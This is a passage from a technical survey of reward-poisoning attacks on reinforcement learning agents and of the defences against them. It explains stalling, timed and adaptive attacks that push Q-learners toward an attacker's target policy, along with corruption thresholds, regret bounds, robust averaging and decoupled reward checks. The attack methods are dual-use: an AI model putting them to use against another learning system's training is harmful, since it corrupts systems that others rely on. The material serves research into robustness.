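To get around this, Li and Yablon propose stalling the agent on an intermediate path. In a second graph, again with pδ at 4, the best path earns 12, an intermediate path earns 6, and the attacker's real target earns 1.5. The gap between the best path and the target is 10.5, too large for the attacker to overcome for long, but the gap between the best path and the intermediate one is only 6. The attacker can indefinitely make the intermediate path appear to earn 10 and the best path 8, by raising one and lowering the other by 4. The agent rarely takes the target path during this time, so that path's average, inflated to 9.5 early on, hardly changes. Near the end of training, the attacker lets the intermediate path's average fall to 9.49, and the agent switches to the target.

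An attacker who just wants to keep the agent from learning the best policy needs only the first stage. That stage can go on forever, and the agent loses 6 in every episode it spends on the intermediate path.

Li and Yablon present stalling as a rule of thumb and do not prove that it is the best strategy. Their proof that the basic attack is optimal covers only agents that sample all paths equally. In small experiments, the concentrated attack did more damage than random noise or the same change spread evenly along the path. Its advantage shrank on graphs with many connections, where it had relied most on free corruption.

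An earlier version has a more serious problem. Li and Yablon, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Online Reinforcement Learning Agents in MDPs*, bound the regret of a greedy agent that chooses between two separate paths by

(combined length of the paths) × pδ²(1 − p) / gap

This is zero when p is 1, yet an attacker who interferes every time, with large enough changes, can reverse the ranking of the two paths. The proof accounts for the randomness that the attacker adds to the readings but not for the shift in their averages, so the bound can't be used to estimate delay.

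### Waiting until the agent is about to learn

A per-episode attacker can also leave most readings true and corrupt one only when the agent is about to correct itself. In the earlier example, the agent had a step size of 0.1 and two actions worth 1 and 0.5. After one corrupted reward lowered its estimate for the better action to 0, seven true readings restored the right order. If the attacker lets six true readings through, which raise the estimate to 0.47, and then replaces the seventh with −4.2, the estimate returns to 0 and the agent needs seven more true readings.

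The agent never again prefers the better action, although six out of seven of its readings for that action are true. With an epsilon of 0.1, this takes about one false reading every 140 steps. The attacker doesn't have to predict when the agent will explore, because it names the better action after every six true readings and keeps naming it until the agent tries that action again.

Timing the attack reduces the number of false readings but not the total change to the rewards. A fixed attacker who cut the better action's reward by slightly more than 0.5 every time would also derail the agent, and seven such cuts total about 3.5, compared with 5.2 for the single timed change. The timed attack would mainly suit an attacker who fears that someone will spot-check the readings.

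*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, uses a simpler timing rule. When the agent's recent average reward rises above a threshold, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1, so the agent's feedback worsens when it has found something that works.

### How large a change is safe?

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed study of attackers who react to the agent's progress. Their agent is an epsilon-greedy Q-learner. At every step, the attacker sees the state, action, reward, next state and the agent's full Q-table, and may change the reward by up to Δ. It tries to make the agent adopt a target policy, which may cover only some of the states. This attacker is much stronger than a per-episode attacker because it can falsify every reward in an episode.

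Zhang and colleagues identify four thresholds for Δ. Their running example is a chain of five states in which each move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The best policy always moves right. The attacker's target policy is the same except in the leftmost state, where the attacker wants the agent to keep bumping into the wall.

| Threshold | What it separates | Value in the chain |
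|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | Below it, the agent always ends up with the best policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ2 | Below it, the attacker can't hold the agent to the target policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ3 | Above it, permanently altered rewards can install the target policy | 0.132 |
| Δ4 | Above it, a fast attack that reacts to the agent is sure to work | 1 |

To prove the first two, they imagine two other learners that follow exactly the same sequence of states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, the other the true reward minus Δ. Whatever the attacker does, the real agent's Q-values stay between theirs. If the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair, those two learners converge to the correct Q-values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker therefore can't reverse the order of two actions whose Q-values differ by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), which gives

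Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest lead of a best action over the next best in the same state

Δ2 uses the target policy's worst shortfall in place of the smallest lead, and Δ3 multiplies that shortfall by (1 + γ)/2. Ma and colleagues found these same lower and upper limits for editing recorded rewards, so the lower limit still holds when the attacker can watch the agent learn. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that their convex program reproduces Δ3 if it constrains the size of each change instead of the size of the reward parameters.

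Any guarantee against this attacker also holds against a per-episode one, though it may be very conservative. For the delivery robot, the smallest lead is 0.19, at the bridge, where crossing is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.81. Δ1 is therefore 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, while the attack on the low-road and crossing rewards needed 0.158.

The guarantee also does not limit how long learning takes. In the corridor where the agent can stop, the smallest lead is 0.961 and γ is 0.99, so Δ1 is 0.0048. A change of 0.001 is well below that, so the agent is certain to learn the best policy eventually if it meets the conditions on step sizes and visits. However, the per-episode attacker made the agent's expected wait for the first success more than 3,000 times as long.

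### Leading the agent to where it can be taught

Above Δ3, the attacker can choose the false rewards before training and does not need to observe the agent afterwards. Zhang and colleagues construct these rewards by raising the Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowering those of the other actions by the same amount, and computing the rewards that would produce the new Q-values. Q-learning then converges to the target policy. Their bound on the convergence time grows as the fifth power of the number of steps the agent needs to try every action in every state. For epsilon-greedy agents, that number can be exponential in the number of states.

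In the chain, for example, the agent starts next to the goal at the right-hand end, and the attacker wants to teach it something at the far left. But the agent also learns from the false rewards to move right everywhere else, so it reaches the far left only through a run of exploratory steps. The attacker has the same difficulty that the agent had in the second corridor.

The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids this by leading the agent to each place in turn. It works as follows:

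1. List the states where the target policy matters, with the one farthest from the start first.
2. Use false rewards to make each step towards the first of these states look best, so that the agent goes there.
3. Once it arrives, use false rewards to make the target action look best in that state.
4. Go on to the next state in the list without undoing what the agent has already learned.

In the chain, the attacker lures the agent to the left end, teaches it to bump into the wall, and then teaches it what to do in each of the remaining states to the right, one after another. If the attacker started near the goal instead, the agent would already prefer to move right in those states and would seldom get any further left.

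At each step, the attacker calculates how much to change the reward so that its desired action has the highest Q-value after the update. If the true reward would leave that action's Q-value x below that of the best alternative, and the attacker wants it ahead by a margin m, it adds (x + m) divided by the step size to the reward. With x = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the change is about 0.44 for a step size of 0.9 and 4 for a step size of 0.1. This attack therefore needs much larger changes against an agent that learns slowly, and the required change can grow without limit as the step size shrinks towards zero.

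Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid worlds, if Δ is large enough never to limit the attacker, the expected time to install the target policy is polynomial in the number of states. The bound is exponential in the number of states the attacker cares about, so the result holds only if that number grows no faster than the logarithm of the total. The contrast with the exponential time for permanently altered rewards rests partly on comparing two upper bounds, but their experiments support it.

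The experiments used chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with Δ = 2, and an agent with an epsilon of 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.9. Another reinforcement-learning program searched for the best attack for attackers who couldn't see the Q-values. With these attacks, the time to install the target policy still grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain. With the Fast Adaptive Attack, it grew only linearly, which is better than the proven bound.

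On the five-state chain, the agent disagreed with the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps under the precomputed false rewards with Δ = 0.2. The Fast Adaptive Attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to about 30 steps, and to 13 after the search program refined it. Much of the advantage depended on the larger Δ. At Δ = 0.1, attackers who could see the Q-values did no better than those who couldn't. Both kinds still succeeded, even though 0.1 is below Δ3, so keeping Δ under that threshold does not protect the agent.

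The search program needed the hand-made Fast Adaptive Attack as a starting point. Without it, the program never installed a complete target policy on the 6-state chain, the 12-state chain or a 10 × 10 grid, probably because it didn't find all the states it had to lead the agent to. When it started from that attack, it installed the harder of two target policies on the grid in about 500 steps, half as many as the hand-made attack took.

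These times measure how quickly an attacker can install a policy when it can change every reward. They don't measure how long an agent takes to learn the best policy when only one entry per episode can be false, and the two times can be almost unrelated. In the chain, an agent that has fully adopted the target policy still starts next to the goal and still moves right, so it earns nearly as much as before. It bumps into the wall only if a run of exploratory steps takes it to the far end. So an attack that installs its policy in 13 steps may barely reduce what the agent earns, while one that never installs any particular policy may keep the agent from its goal for millions of steps. The attackers in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* have an aim closer to causing delay, since they try to lower the agent's return without forcing a policy on it.

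## What bounds exist on the slowdown

The slowdowns worked out so far apply only to particular learners on particular tasks. Theorists have also proved bounds for every task of a given size, but most of these bounds assume that the attacker's total change to the rewards is limited. An attacker who permanently alters one reward has no such limit, and some attacks of this kind defeat every possible learner.

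### Two tasks that look the same

Suppose that in one task the low road truly earns 0.6, but an attacker raises its reading to 1. In a second task, the low road earns 1 and there is no attacker. The high road earns 0.9 in both. The delivery robot gets the same readings in both tasks, so it behaves the same way in both, however long it trains. Compared with taking the better road, each trip on the low road loses 0.3 in the first task, and each trip on the high road loses 0.1 in the second. If the robot takes the high road in a share x of its episodes, it loses an average of 0.3 × (1 − x) per episode in the first task and 0.1 × x in the second. The larger of these two losses is smallest at x = 0.75, where both equal 0.075.

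A robot that learns the best policy whenever nobody interferes will take the low road in the second task, so it must also take it in the first. The same reasoning covers any attack beyond the flip threshold, provided the false reward could have been true. The threshold therefore applies to every learner that works properly without an attacker, not just Q-learning.

Everitt and colleagues describe the dilemma of their shower robot in similar terms. The robot could distrust the high reward for showering and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is correct.

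If the attacker interferes in both tasks, each change can be half as large. Raising 0.6 to 0.8 in one task and lowering 1 to 0.8 in the other makes the two tasks look the same. In general, if the attacker can change a reward entry by up to Δ, and one policy collects that entry N more times per episode than another, there are two tasks in which the policies appear equally good, but one policy is better by ΔN in the first task and the other is better by ΔN in the second. Every learner therefore loses at least ΔN/2 per episode in one of the two tasks.

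With more options, the robot can lose more. Suppose ten roads all appear to be worth 0.5, but one is truly worth 0.5 + Δ and a fixed attacker has lowered its reading by Δ. Any of the ten could be the good one. However the robot chooses, there is at least one road it takes in no more than a tenth of its episodes. If that is the good road, the robot loses at least 0.9Δ per episode on average.

A per-episode attacker can treat a whole set of entries this way if no episode contains two of them. If the good road is worth 0.5 + Δ and the other nine are worth 0.5 − Δ, an attacker who always knows which road the robot will take can make every road appear to be worth 0.5 by changing one entry per episode. The robot then loses at least 1.8Δ per episode in one of the ten possible tasks, twice as much as under the fixed attacker.

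Proofs about offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, use the same technique. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares two tasks with the same transitions but different rewards, and places a reward at a single state-action pair. That reward is 1 with probability SAε/2, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the share of the data that the attacker may corrupt. If the data cover all SA pairs evenly, an attacker who targets only one pair can falsify a share SAε of its recorded rewards. With 40 pairs and an ε of 1%, that share is 40%, more than enough to hide a reward that is 1 only 20% of the time.

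*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) puts its reward in a leaf of a branching tree. Deeper trees have fewer recorded visits per leaf, which lets the attacker hide a larger reward. A fixed attacker has no limit on its total corruption, so it doesn't need a rarely visited entry.

### Guarantees when the total corruption is limited

An agent can recover if the attacker's changes have a limited total. Let K be the number of episodes and C the corruption level. The best guarantees keep regret below

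a√K + bC

where a and b depend on the size of the task. (Most also contain logarithms, which the calculations here leave out.) The first term is the cost of learning without an attacker, and the second is what the attacker can add.

This work began with bandits. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme pointed out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) that a small amount of corruption can make standard learners discard the best arm. They instead run several learners in parallel, each learning from a different share of the rounds. If 100 rounds have false rewards, a learner that sees one round in 128 gets less than one false reward on average. It learns slowly, but it can correct faster learners that the attacker has misled. This doesn't help against a fixed attacker, because every sample contains the same share of false rewards.

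The slow learner's delay multiplies the main term of the regret bound by C. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know C and has a regret bound where C is in a separate, added term. The paper also proves that no learner can avoid a loss proportional to C.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to tasks with several steps, where the attacker may corrupt both rewards and transitions. In bandits, a learner can rule out bad arms and choose at random among the rest, but the paper showed that doing this in tasks with several steps can cause regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The algorithm's learners therefore explore optimistically, but only among actions that the more cautious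 learners haven't ruled out. A cautious learner may have no data on the states a faster one visits, so the algorithm sometimes switches to a more cautious learner partway through an episode.

*Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris et al.) proves a regret bound that grows as (1 + C)√K + C², where K is the number of episodes and C is the number that are corrupted. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) reduces this to √K + C², but its algorithm is computationally inefficient. Neither bound is useful if C exceeds √K, which is 100 corrupted episodes out of 10,000.

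Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the square on C. An algorithm by Wu and colleagues had already achieved √K + C, the best possible growth, but it needed to be given C in advance. Wei and colleagues run several such learners, each assuming a different C. A learner that assumes too little corruption may be wrong about the task, while one that assumes too much explores more than necessary. The combined algorithm divides the episodes among the learners and achieves √K + C without knowing C. If there is a large gap between the best policy and the second best, the first term shrinks from √K to 1/gap.

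Ye, He and colleagues (2024) also reached a bound of √K + C in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, for agents that learn an explicit model of the transitions. Their guarantee doesn't apply to false rewards, because they assume that the attacker changes where the agent goes next and that the agent already knows the rewards.

### What counts as corruption

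These papers count corruption differently, which matters a lot when the attacker alters only one entry. For example, a fixed attacker might change one reward by 0.01 for 10,000 episodes, while the agent collects that reward once in each of 500 of them.

| What C adds up | Used by | C in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the task differs from the true one | Lykouris and colleagues | 10,000 |
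| The largest change to any entry in each episode | Wei and colleagues | 100 |
| Changes to rewards that the agent reads | Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | 5 |

The first count ignores the size of the change. The second would still be 100 if the attacker changed every entry by 0.01, so a guarantee based on it is no stronger when the attacker can change only one entry.

The third count gives the smallest number, but it lets an attacker do more harm per unit of C. Suppose one road is known to earn 0.5 and nine others read 0. One of the nine might truly earn 1, with an attacker cutting its readings to 0 until the changes add up to 100. To rule this out, the agent must try each of the nine roads more than 100 times. If none of them earns 1, the agent loses 0.5 on each of these roughly 900 tries, or about 450 in total. If it skips the tries and one of the roads does earn 1, it may lose 0.5 per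 episode forever. The loss from guarding against a single false entry therefore grows with the number of entries that might be false.

Under the second count, the attacker would use up its budget of 100 in 100 episodes, whether or not the agent took the hidden road. Even so, for the learner that Wei and colleagues use for ordinary reward tables, b includes the number of entries, SA, and a power of the episode length.

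A one-off corruption can also raise the bound more in linear MDPs, where many state-action pairs share features. The bound for the computationally efficient algorithm from Wei and colleagues replaces C with the square root of the product of K and the sum of the squared changes. For a fixed attacker who changes one entry by δ in every episode, this term is δK, as before. But for a single change of size 1 over 10,000 episodes, it is 100 instead of 1. The version of the algorithm that avoids this increase is computationally inefficient.

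### From regret to learning time

A regret bound limits learning time, if the agent counts as having learned once its average regret is at most a tolerance τ. Without an attacker, average regret after K episodes is at most a/√K for some constant a, so learning takes at most (a/τ)² episodes. With a = 3 and τ = 0.03, that is 10,000 episodes.

If C stays fixed, as it does after a one-off corruption, the average regret is at most a/√K + bC/K. Setting this equal to τ and solving for √K gives

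√K = (a + √(a² + 4τbC)) / (2τ)

The inner square root is at most a + 2τbC/a. Substituting this and squaring shows that the attack adds at most

2bC/τ episodes

to the guaranteed learning time. With b = 1, a single false reading that is off by 1 adds at most 67 episodes to the 10,000.

If the attacker changes one entry by δ in every episode, C is δK and the average regret is at most a/√K + bδ. The second part never shrinks, so the first has to fall below τ − bδ. This multiplies the guaranteed learning time by

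1 / (1 − bδ/τ)²

The factor is 4 if bδ is half the tolerance τ and 100 if it is nine tenths. If bδ is at least τ, there is no guarantee. For a bound whose first term depends on the gap instead of √K, the same steps give a factor of 1/(1 − bδ/τ), which is 2 at half the tolerance and 10 at nine tenths.

The next table converts the published forms of the bound, using a = 3, b = 1, τ = 0.03 and a constant of 1 on C² throughout to make them comparable. The real constants on C² differ and are usually much larger.

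| Learner | Form of the bound | Must know C? | Ten episodes, each with a change of 1 | One entry changed by 0.01 in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | √K + C | Yes | About 10,700 | 22,500 |
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√K + C² | No | About 1.2 million | No guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues | √K + C² | No | About 16,000 | No guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues | √K + C | No | About 10,700 | 22,500 |

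With realistic constants, even the best of these guarantees fails when a fixed attacker makes very small changes. In a task with 100 entries, b is at least 100, so a tolerance of 0.03 leaves no guarantee once the attacker changes an entry by 0.0003 in every episode.

These upper bounds must hold even for the hardest task of the same size and the most damaging attack, so the agent may learn much sooner than they suggest. For example, if the attacker raises the low road's reading from 0.6 to 0.8, the high road still looks better and a good learner's regret almost stops growing. The bound still grows by 0.2b per episode, because in another task the same change could make the worse option look better.

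The slowdown can also exceed this factor, because the factor is a ratio of guaranteed learning times rather than actual ones. Suppose the guarantee is 10,000 episodes without an attacker and 40,000 with one, but the agent needs only 500 without an attacker. An attack that makes it take the full 40,000 episodes slows it by a factor of 80, although the guaranteed time rose only by a factor of 4. An upper limit on the slowdown would also require a lower limit on the number of episodes the agent needs without an attacker.

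### Changing rewards and false readings

Bounds based on C are of little use if an attacker controls the same step in every episode, because C then grows in proportion to K. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) make this criticism in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* and propose a different model. In their model, an adversary chooses the transitions at a fixed set of Λ steps in each episode, such as the point where a message passes through a vulnerable router. The other transitions follow fixed probabilities, while the losses (in effect, negative rewards) may change arbitrarily between episodes at every step.

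The main difficulty is that a policy no longer reaches each state with a stable probability. Schlisselberg and colleagues solve this by tracking that probability separately for each possible outcome of the adversarial steps. Suppose an adversary decides which of two bridges a robot reaches. The chance of reaching the first bridge can vary between episodes, but what happens afterward doesn't, so the robot can learn a plan for each bridge.

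Regret grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, and is exponential in the number of adversarial steps per episode, Λ, rather than in the full episode length. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and regret is measured against policies that depend only on the current state, it is roughly at most H√(K S³ A^(Λ+1)), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Each extra adversarial step then multiplies the bound on learning time by A. If the steps are scattered and the comparison policies may use the episode's full history, the factor is S²A. With ten states and four actions, each extra step multiplies the bound by 400 in the scattered case and by 4 in the consecutive case.

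The agent has to know which steps are adversarial. A more general version removes this requirement, but its regret grows as K^(2/3), so halving the tolerance multiplies the learning time by eight instead of four.

This result does not protect against false rewards, even though the losses can be adversarial at every step and the bound contains no C, because it assumes that the altered losses are real. If the customer truly starts paying 1 for deliveries by the low road, a robot that switches to it loses nothing. If only the reading rises to 1, the robot sees the same numbers and also switches, but it loses 0.3 per episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues' theorem defines regret relative to the best fixed policy for the altered losses, so this robot's regret would still be low.

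Wei and colleagues' survey of earlier bounds shows that a bound can depend heavily on whether regret is measured with the altered rewards or the original ones. One algorithm has regret of at most about √K under the altered rewards, no matter how large C is, but its bound becomes √K + C under the original rewards.

Lykouris and colleagues use a stricter definition of regret, which compares the agent with one that knows each episode's altered task in advance. An attacker can set every reward to 0 except those for the actions the agent is least likely to choose. Over C episodes of H steps each, with rewards of up to 1, this causes an unavoidable loss of about CH. Part of that loss comes from rewards that exist only in the altered episodes, so that part would disappear if regret were measured by the original rewards.

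### Exactly one altered entry

No published theorem seems to bound the learning time when an attacker alters exactly one entry, either permanently or with a new change in each episode. Li and Yablon's model comes closest, but they don't bound how long the agent needs to learn the best path. Zhang and colleagues bound the time until the attacker's policy is in place. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) analyses a learner that receives a new sample for every state-action pair in every round, so the learner never has to explore.

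Existing guarantees do imply a bound for each kind of attacker. The two derivations below are worked examples, not published theorems.

Take a fixed attacker first. The altered task is still an ordinary task with fixed rewards, so a learner whose regret is at most a√K in every such task keeps that guarantee, measured by the rewards it reads. What remains is to convert apparent regret into true regret. If a policy truly trails the best one by g but appears to trail it by only g′, each episode spent on it costs g/g′ times as much as it seems to. Let ρ be the largest such ratio over all policies. As long as the change stays below the flip threshold, true regret is at most ρ × a√K, and the guaranteed learning time rises by a factor of

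ρ²

Raising the low road's reading from 0.6 to 0.8 shrinks its apparent gap from 0.3 to 0.1, so ρ is 3 and the factor ρ² is 9. Adding 0.1 to the reward for turning back at the bridge shrinks the gap for circling from 0.9 to 0.43, which gives a factor of about 4.5. With only two policies and one visit per episode, ρ² is the same as the gap-squared rule from earlier, but here it is an upper limit for any learner with a √K guarantee.

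For a per-episode attacker, the rewards have no fixed values, but learners built for changing rewards still have regret of at most a√K if the altered rewards count as real. Suppose the attacker chooses an entry and a change of up to Δ before each episode starts, and no policy collects an entry more than once per episode. The change can then alter the comparison between the best policy and the agent's policy by at most Δ in that episode. Adding this up gives

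true regret ≤ a√K + ΔK

For a single corrupted reward, the earlier bound applies with b = 1, regardless of how many reward entries the task has. The guaranteed learning time rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − Δ/τ)², as long as Δ is below the tolerance τ. If some policies collect an entry up to N times more often than others, ΔN replaces Δ.

This bound guarantees that a learner can meet any tolerance for average regret above Δ, which leaves little room for improvement. In the example with ten roads, no learner could guarantee an average regret below 0.9Δ, even against a fixed attacker. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who sees the robot's choice before deciding what to falsify, because such an attacker can force a loss of 1.8Δ.

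The per-episode bound also applies to fixed attackers, and it is sometimes better than the ρ² bound. If the true gap is 0.001 and a fixed attacker raises the rival's reward by 0.002, the agent learns the wrong policy and the ρ² bound gives no guarantee. But the wrong policy loses only 0.001 in reward per episode, and with a tolerance of 0.03, the per-episode bound limits the slowdown to a factor of 1.15. If the gap is 0.3 and the change is 0.2, the per-episode bound gives no guarantee at that tolerance, while the ρ² bound limits the slowdown to a factor of 9.

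These factors multiply a baseline bound that can already be very large. With no adversarial transitions, the largest term in Schlisselberg and colleagues' bound is roughly H²S√(AK). For a task with five states, two actions and five steps, and a tolerance of 0.03, this guarantees learning within about 35 million episodes, before counting constants and logarithms. In the five-state corridor where the agent can stop, epsilon-greedy Q-learning learned the route in an average of 62 episodes.

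Neither bound applies to epsilon-greedy Q-learning, because it has no √K guarantee. In that corridor, a false reward of just 0.001 made it learn ten times more slowly.

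## Choosing a learner that limits the damage

The right defence depends mainly on how many readings of the altered entry are still true. If most are, the agent can recover the true reward by averaging its readings more carefully. A fixed attacker falsifies every reading of one entry, so no method of averaging helps, and the agent needs another source of information about that reward.

### When most readings of an entry are true

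In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra proved that corrupting a small fraction of rewards can push ordinary Q-learning's estimates arbitrarily far from the true values. Their example has five states. In state 1, going left earns d and going right earns −d. Left usually leads to state 2 and right to state 3. Both states give a reward of 1 per step until the agent reaches a dead end (state 4 or 5), where the reward is 0. The two sides are otherwise identical, so left is better by 2d.

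The attacker falsifies each reading in state 1 with probability ε, reporting −C for left and C for right. As in the earlier case of two actions worth 1 and −1, rare false readings can make the worse action look better. The error also grows without limit as C increases. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 9,999, the average readings are −99 for left and 99 for right, so both Q-values are wrong by 100. Falsifying only the readings for left would also be enough to change the policy, since at the same ε, false readings just below −199 make right look better.

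Maity and Mitra's remedy is to replace the raw reading in the Q-learning update with a robust average of all the agent's readings of that entry so far. For an entry with M readings, the learner does the following:

1. Split the readings into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and find a lower and an upper cut-off, with a share ζ of the readings beyond each.
3. In the second half, move every reading outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off.
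4. Average the second half.

The share ζ is 8ε + 24 ln(4/δ)/M, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Because ζ is well above the share of false readings, the attacker can't move the cut-offs far, and a false reading of −9,999 does no more harm than one at the lower cut-off. The average may still be badly wrong by chance, so the learner also caps its size and tightens the cap as readings accumulate.

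If fewer than one in 16 readings is false, the largest error in any Q-value after T rounds is, with high probability and leaving out logarithms, at most of the order

r̄ / ((1 − γ)^2.5 × √T) + r̄ × √ε / (1 − γ)

where r̄ is the largest size a true reward can have. The first term matches known bounds for Q-learning without an attack. The second never shrinks, but it depends only on the share of false readings and not on how false they are.

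The filter needs a lot of data. With 100 entries, 10,000 rounds and an overall failure chance of 5%, the learner must set δ very low because the average could fail at any entry in any round. This makes the term 24 ln(4/δ) about 453. With ε at 1%, the lower cut-off is then above the upper one until the entry has about 1,080 readings. A practical version would need less cautious constants.

### Learning from a single run

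The 2024 method also needs a new reading of every entry in every round, which an agent moving through a task doesn't get. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this requirement. Its agent follows one path and reads one reward per step. Each reading is corrupted at random with probability ε, and the attacker then chooses the false value with full knowledge of what has happened so far.

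Successive steps along a path are correlated, which complicates the averaging, so the learner uses only every τ-th step. The value of τ depends on how many steps it takes for the agent's position to become independent of its earlier position. If that takes ten steps, a learner with a million steps of data and a 5% chance of failure uses one step in 260.

Apart from factors for the size and noise of the rewards, the error is at most of the order

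√τ / (λ^1.5 × (1 − γ)^2.5 × √T) + √ε / (λ × (1 − γ))

Here λ is the share of steps on which the agent visits its least-visited entry. If λ falls from 10% to 1%, the lasting error in the second term can grow tenfold. The first term grows by a factor of about 32, so the guaranteed time to reach a given accuracy grows a thousandfold.

The guarantee assumes that the agent explores with a fixed random policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state. Such an agent can't fall into the exploration trap of the two corridors, since false rewards don't affect where it goes. But it collects little reward during training, because it never acts on what it has learned. The guarantee doesn't cover an epsilon-greedy agent, which acts on its estimates.

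Maity and Mitra also proved that no learner can avoid a lasting error of the order √ε/(1 − γ) when rewards are noisy, however much data it has. Suppose, for example, that a task has one state and one action. In one version, the true reward is always 0, but one reading in a hundred is falsely 10. In another, no reading is corrupted and the reward really is 10 one time in a hundred. The true average reward is 0 in the first version and 0.1 in the second, so with γ = 0.9 the true Q-values are 0 and 1. Because the readings look the same in both versions, every learner is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

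This problem disappears if the rewards have no noise, as in the delivery robot's task. Maity and Mitra point out that the median of an entry's readings then equals the true reward, as long as more than half of the readings are true. The median also defeats the attacker who waits until the agent is about to correct itself, because that attacker falsified only one in seven readings of the better action, which leaves the median at its true value of 1. But if an optimistic learner's only reading of an arm is false, the median is false too and can't prevent the lockout.

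### Fewer updates from larger batches

The lower limit on the error doesn't contain λ, but the bound for the single-run learner does, so it was unclear whether rarely visited entries really made false rewards more harmful. Maity and Mitra (2026) showed in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* that rarely visited entries need not have this effect.

The new learner divides training into batches and keeps its Q-values fixed during each one. At the end of a batch, it computes a robust average of the rewards for each entry and another of the estimated values of the states that followed, then updates every entry once. The earlier learners updated after every step, using a single next state, which made each update noisy. With batches, the lasting error from false rewards is of the order √ε/(1 − γ), which matches the lower limit. The guaranteed learning time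 grows as 1/λ instead of 1/λ³, so reducing λ from 10% to 1% multiplies that time by ten instead of a thousand.

However, with 100 equally visited entries, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee takes effect only after about 64 million steps, in which the learner makes only 360 updates. The learner must also store every reading in the current batch, and the designer needs an upper limit on ε and an estimate of λ. The proof assumes that the agent's state at each step is an independent random draw, though Maity and Mitra expect it to extend to a single run.

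In tests on a grid world with 100 states and 40 actions, where the false rewards were −1,000,000, ordinary Q-learning made large errors even when only one reading in a thousand was false. The batch learner settled near the true Q-values, including when 20% of readings were false.

Maity and Mitra explain that λ drops out because the attacker controls what to inject but not when. If readings are falsified at random, every entry has about the same share of false readings, however rarely the agent visits it. An attacker that could choose when to inject could put all its false readings into one rare entry and falsify a share ε/λ of that entry's readings. If 1% of all readings may be false, that is half the readings of an entry visited on 2% of steps, and all the readings of one visited on 1% of steps. To keep the share below one in 16, the agent would have to visit the entry on more than 16%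 of its steps.

### An entry that always reads false

A fixed attacker does this. Suppose the delivery robot collects the low-road reward on 1% of its steps, and the attacker always raises the reading from 0.6 to 1. Every reading of the low road is then false, even though 99% of the robot's readings overall are true. The median and the robust average of the low-road readings are both 1, and larger batches only increase the robot's confidence in that incorrect value.

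The 2024 method has the same limitation, even though it allows the attacker to choose when to attack. In that setting, each round gives one reading of every entry, so an attacker who may corrupt 1% of the rounds can falsify at most 1% of any entry's readings. A fixed attacker, by contrast, falsifies all of an entry's readings. A per-episode attacker can falsify all the readings of every entry in a set if no episode contains two of those entries and the attacker knows which one will come up.

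Robust Q-learning therefore protects against isolated or occasional false readings, but not against a permanently false entry, where it may slow learning because of the amount of data it needs.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues proved that when corruption is unlimited, every agent has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. They constructed a set of tasks in which at most two states give false rewards, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states have fairly high true rewards. An agent that knows all this and uses Bayesian reasoning to maximise its true reward will explore, then settle on the state whose observed reward best suggests a high true reward. In the worst case, that state is corrupt and its true reward is almost zero. The agent sees no later evidence of this, so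 its regret is close to the maximum.

The difficulty is that an ordinary agent can learn a state's reward only by visiting that state. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent also learn about a state's reward from other states, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning. Suppose a task has two states, at most one of which gives false information, and the agent can get reports of both rewards in either state. If the reports from the two states agree, they must be true, because at least one state gives only true information. An ordinary agent gets only one report of each reward, so it can't tell whether either report is false.

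With more states, the agent can learn a reward if a state known to be safe reports it. It can also take a majority vote, which works with more than 2q reports if at most q states are corrupt. Three reports are therefore enough if only one state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every reward meets one of these conditions and the agent can reach all the states, it can learn the true rewards in a finite expected time.

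The delivery robot could use the company's accounts as its second source. If it can check at the depot what low-road deliveries pay, a false reading on the low road no longer matters. But this works only if the corruption is limited to readings taken in a particular place. An attacker who can change the recorded low-road reward wherever the robot looks it up will make every source show the same wrong number.

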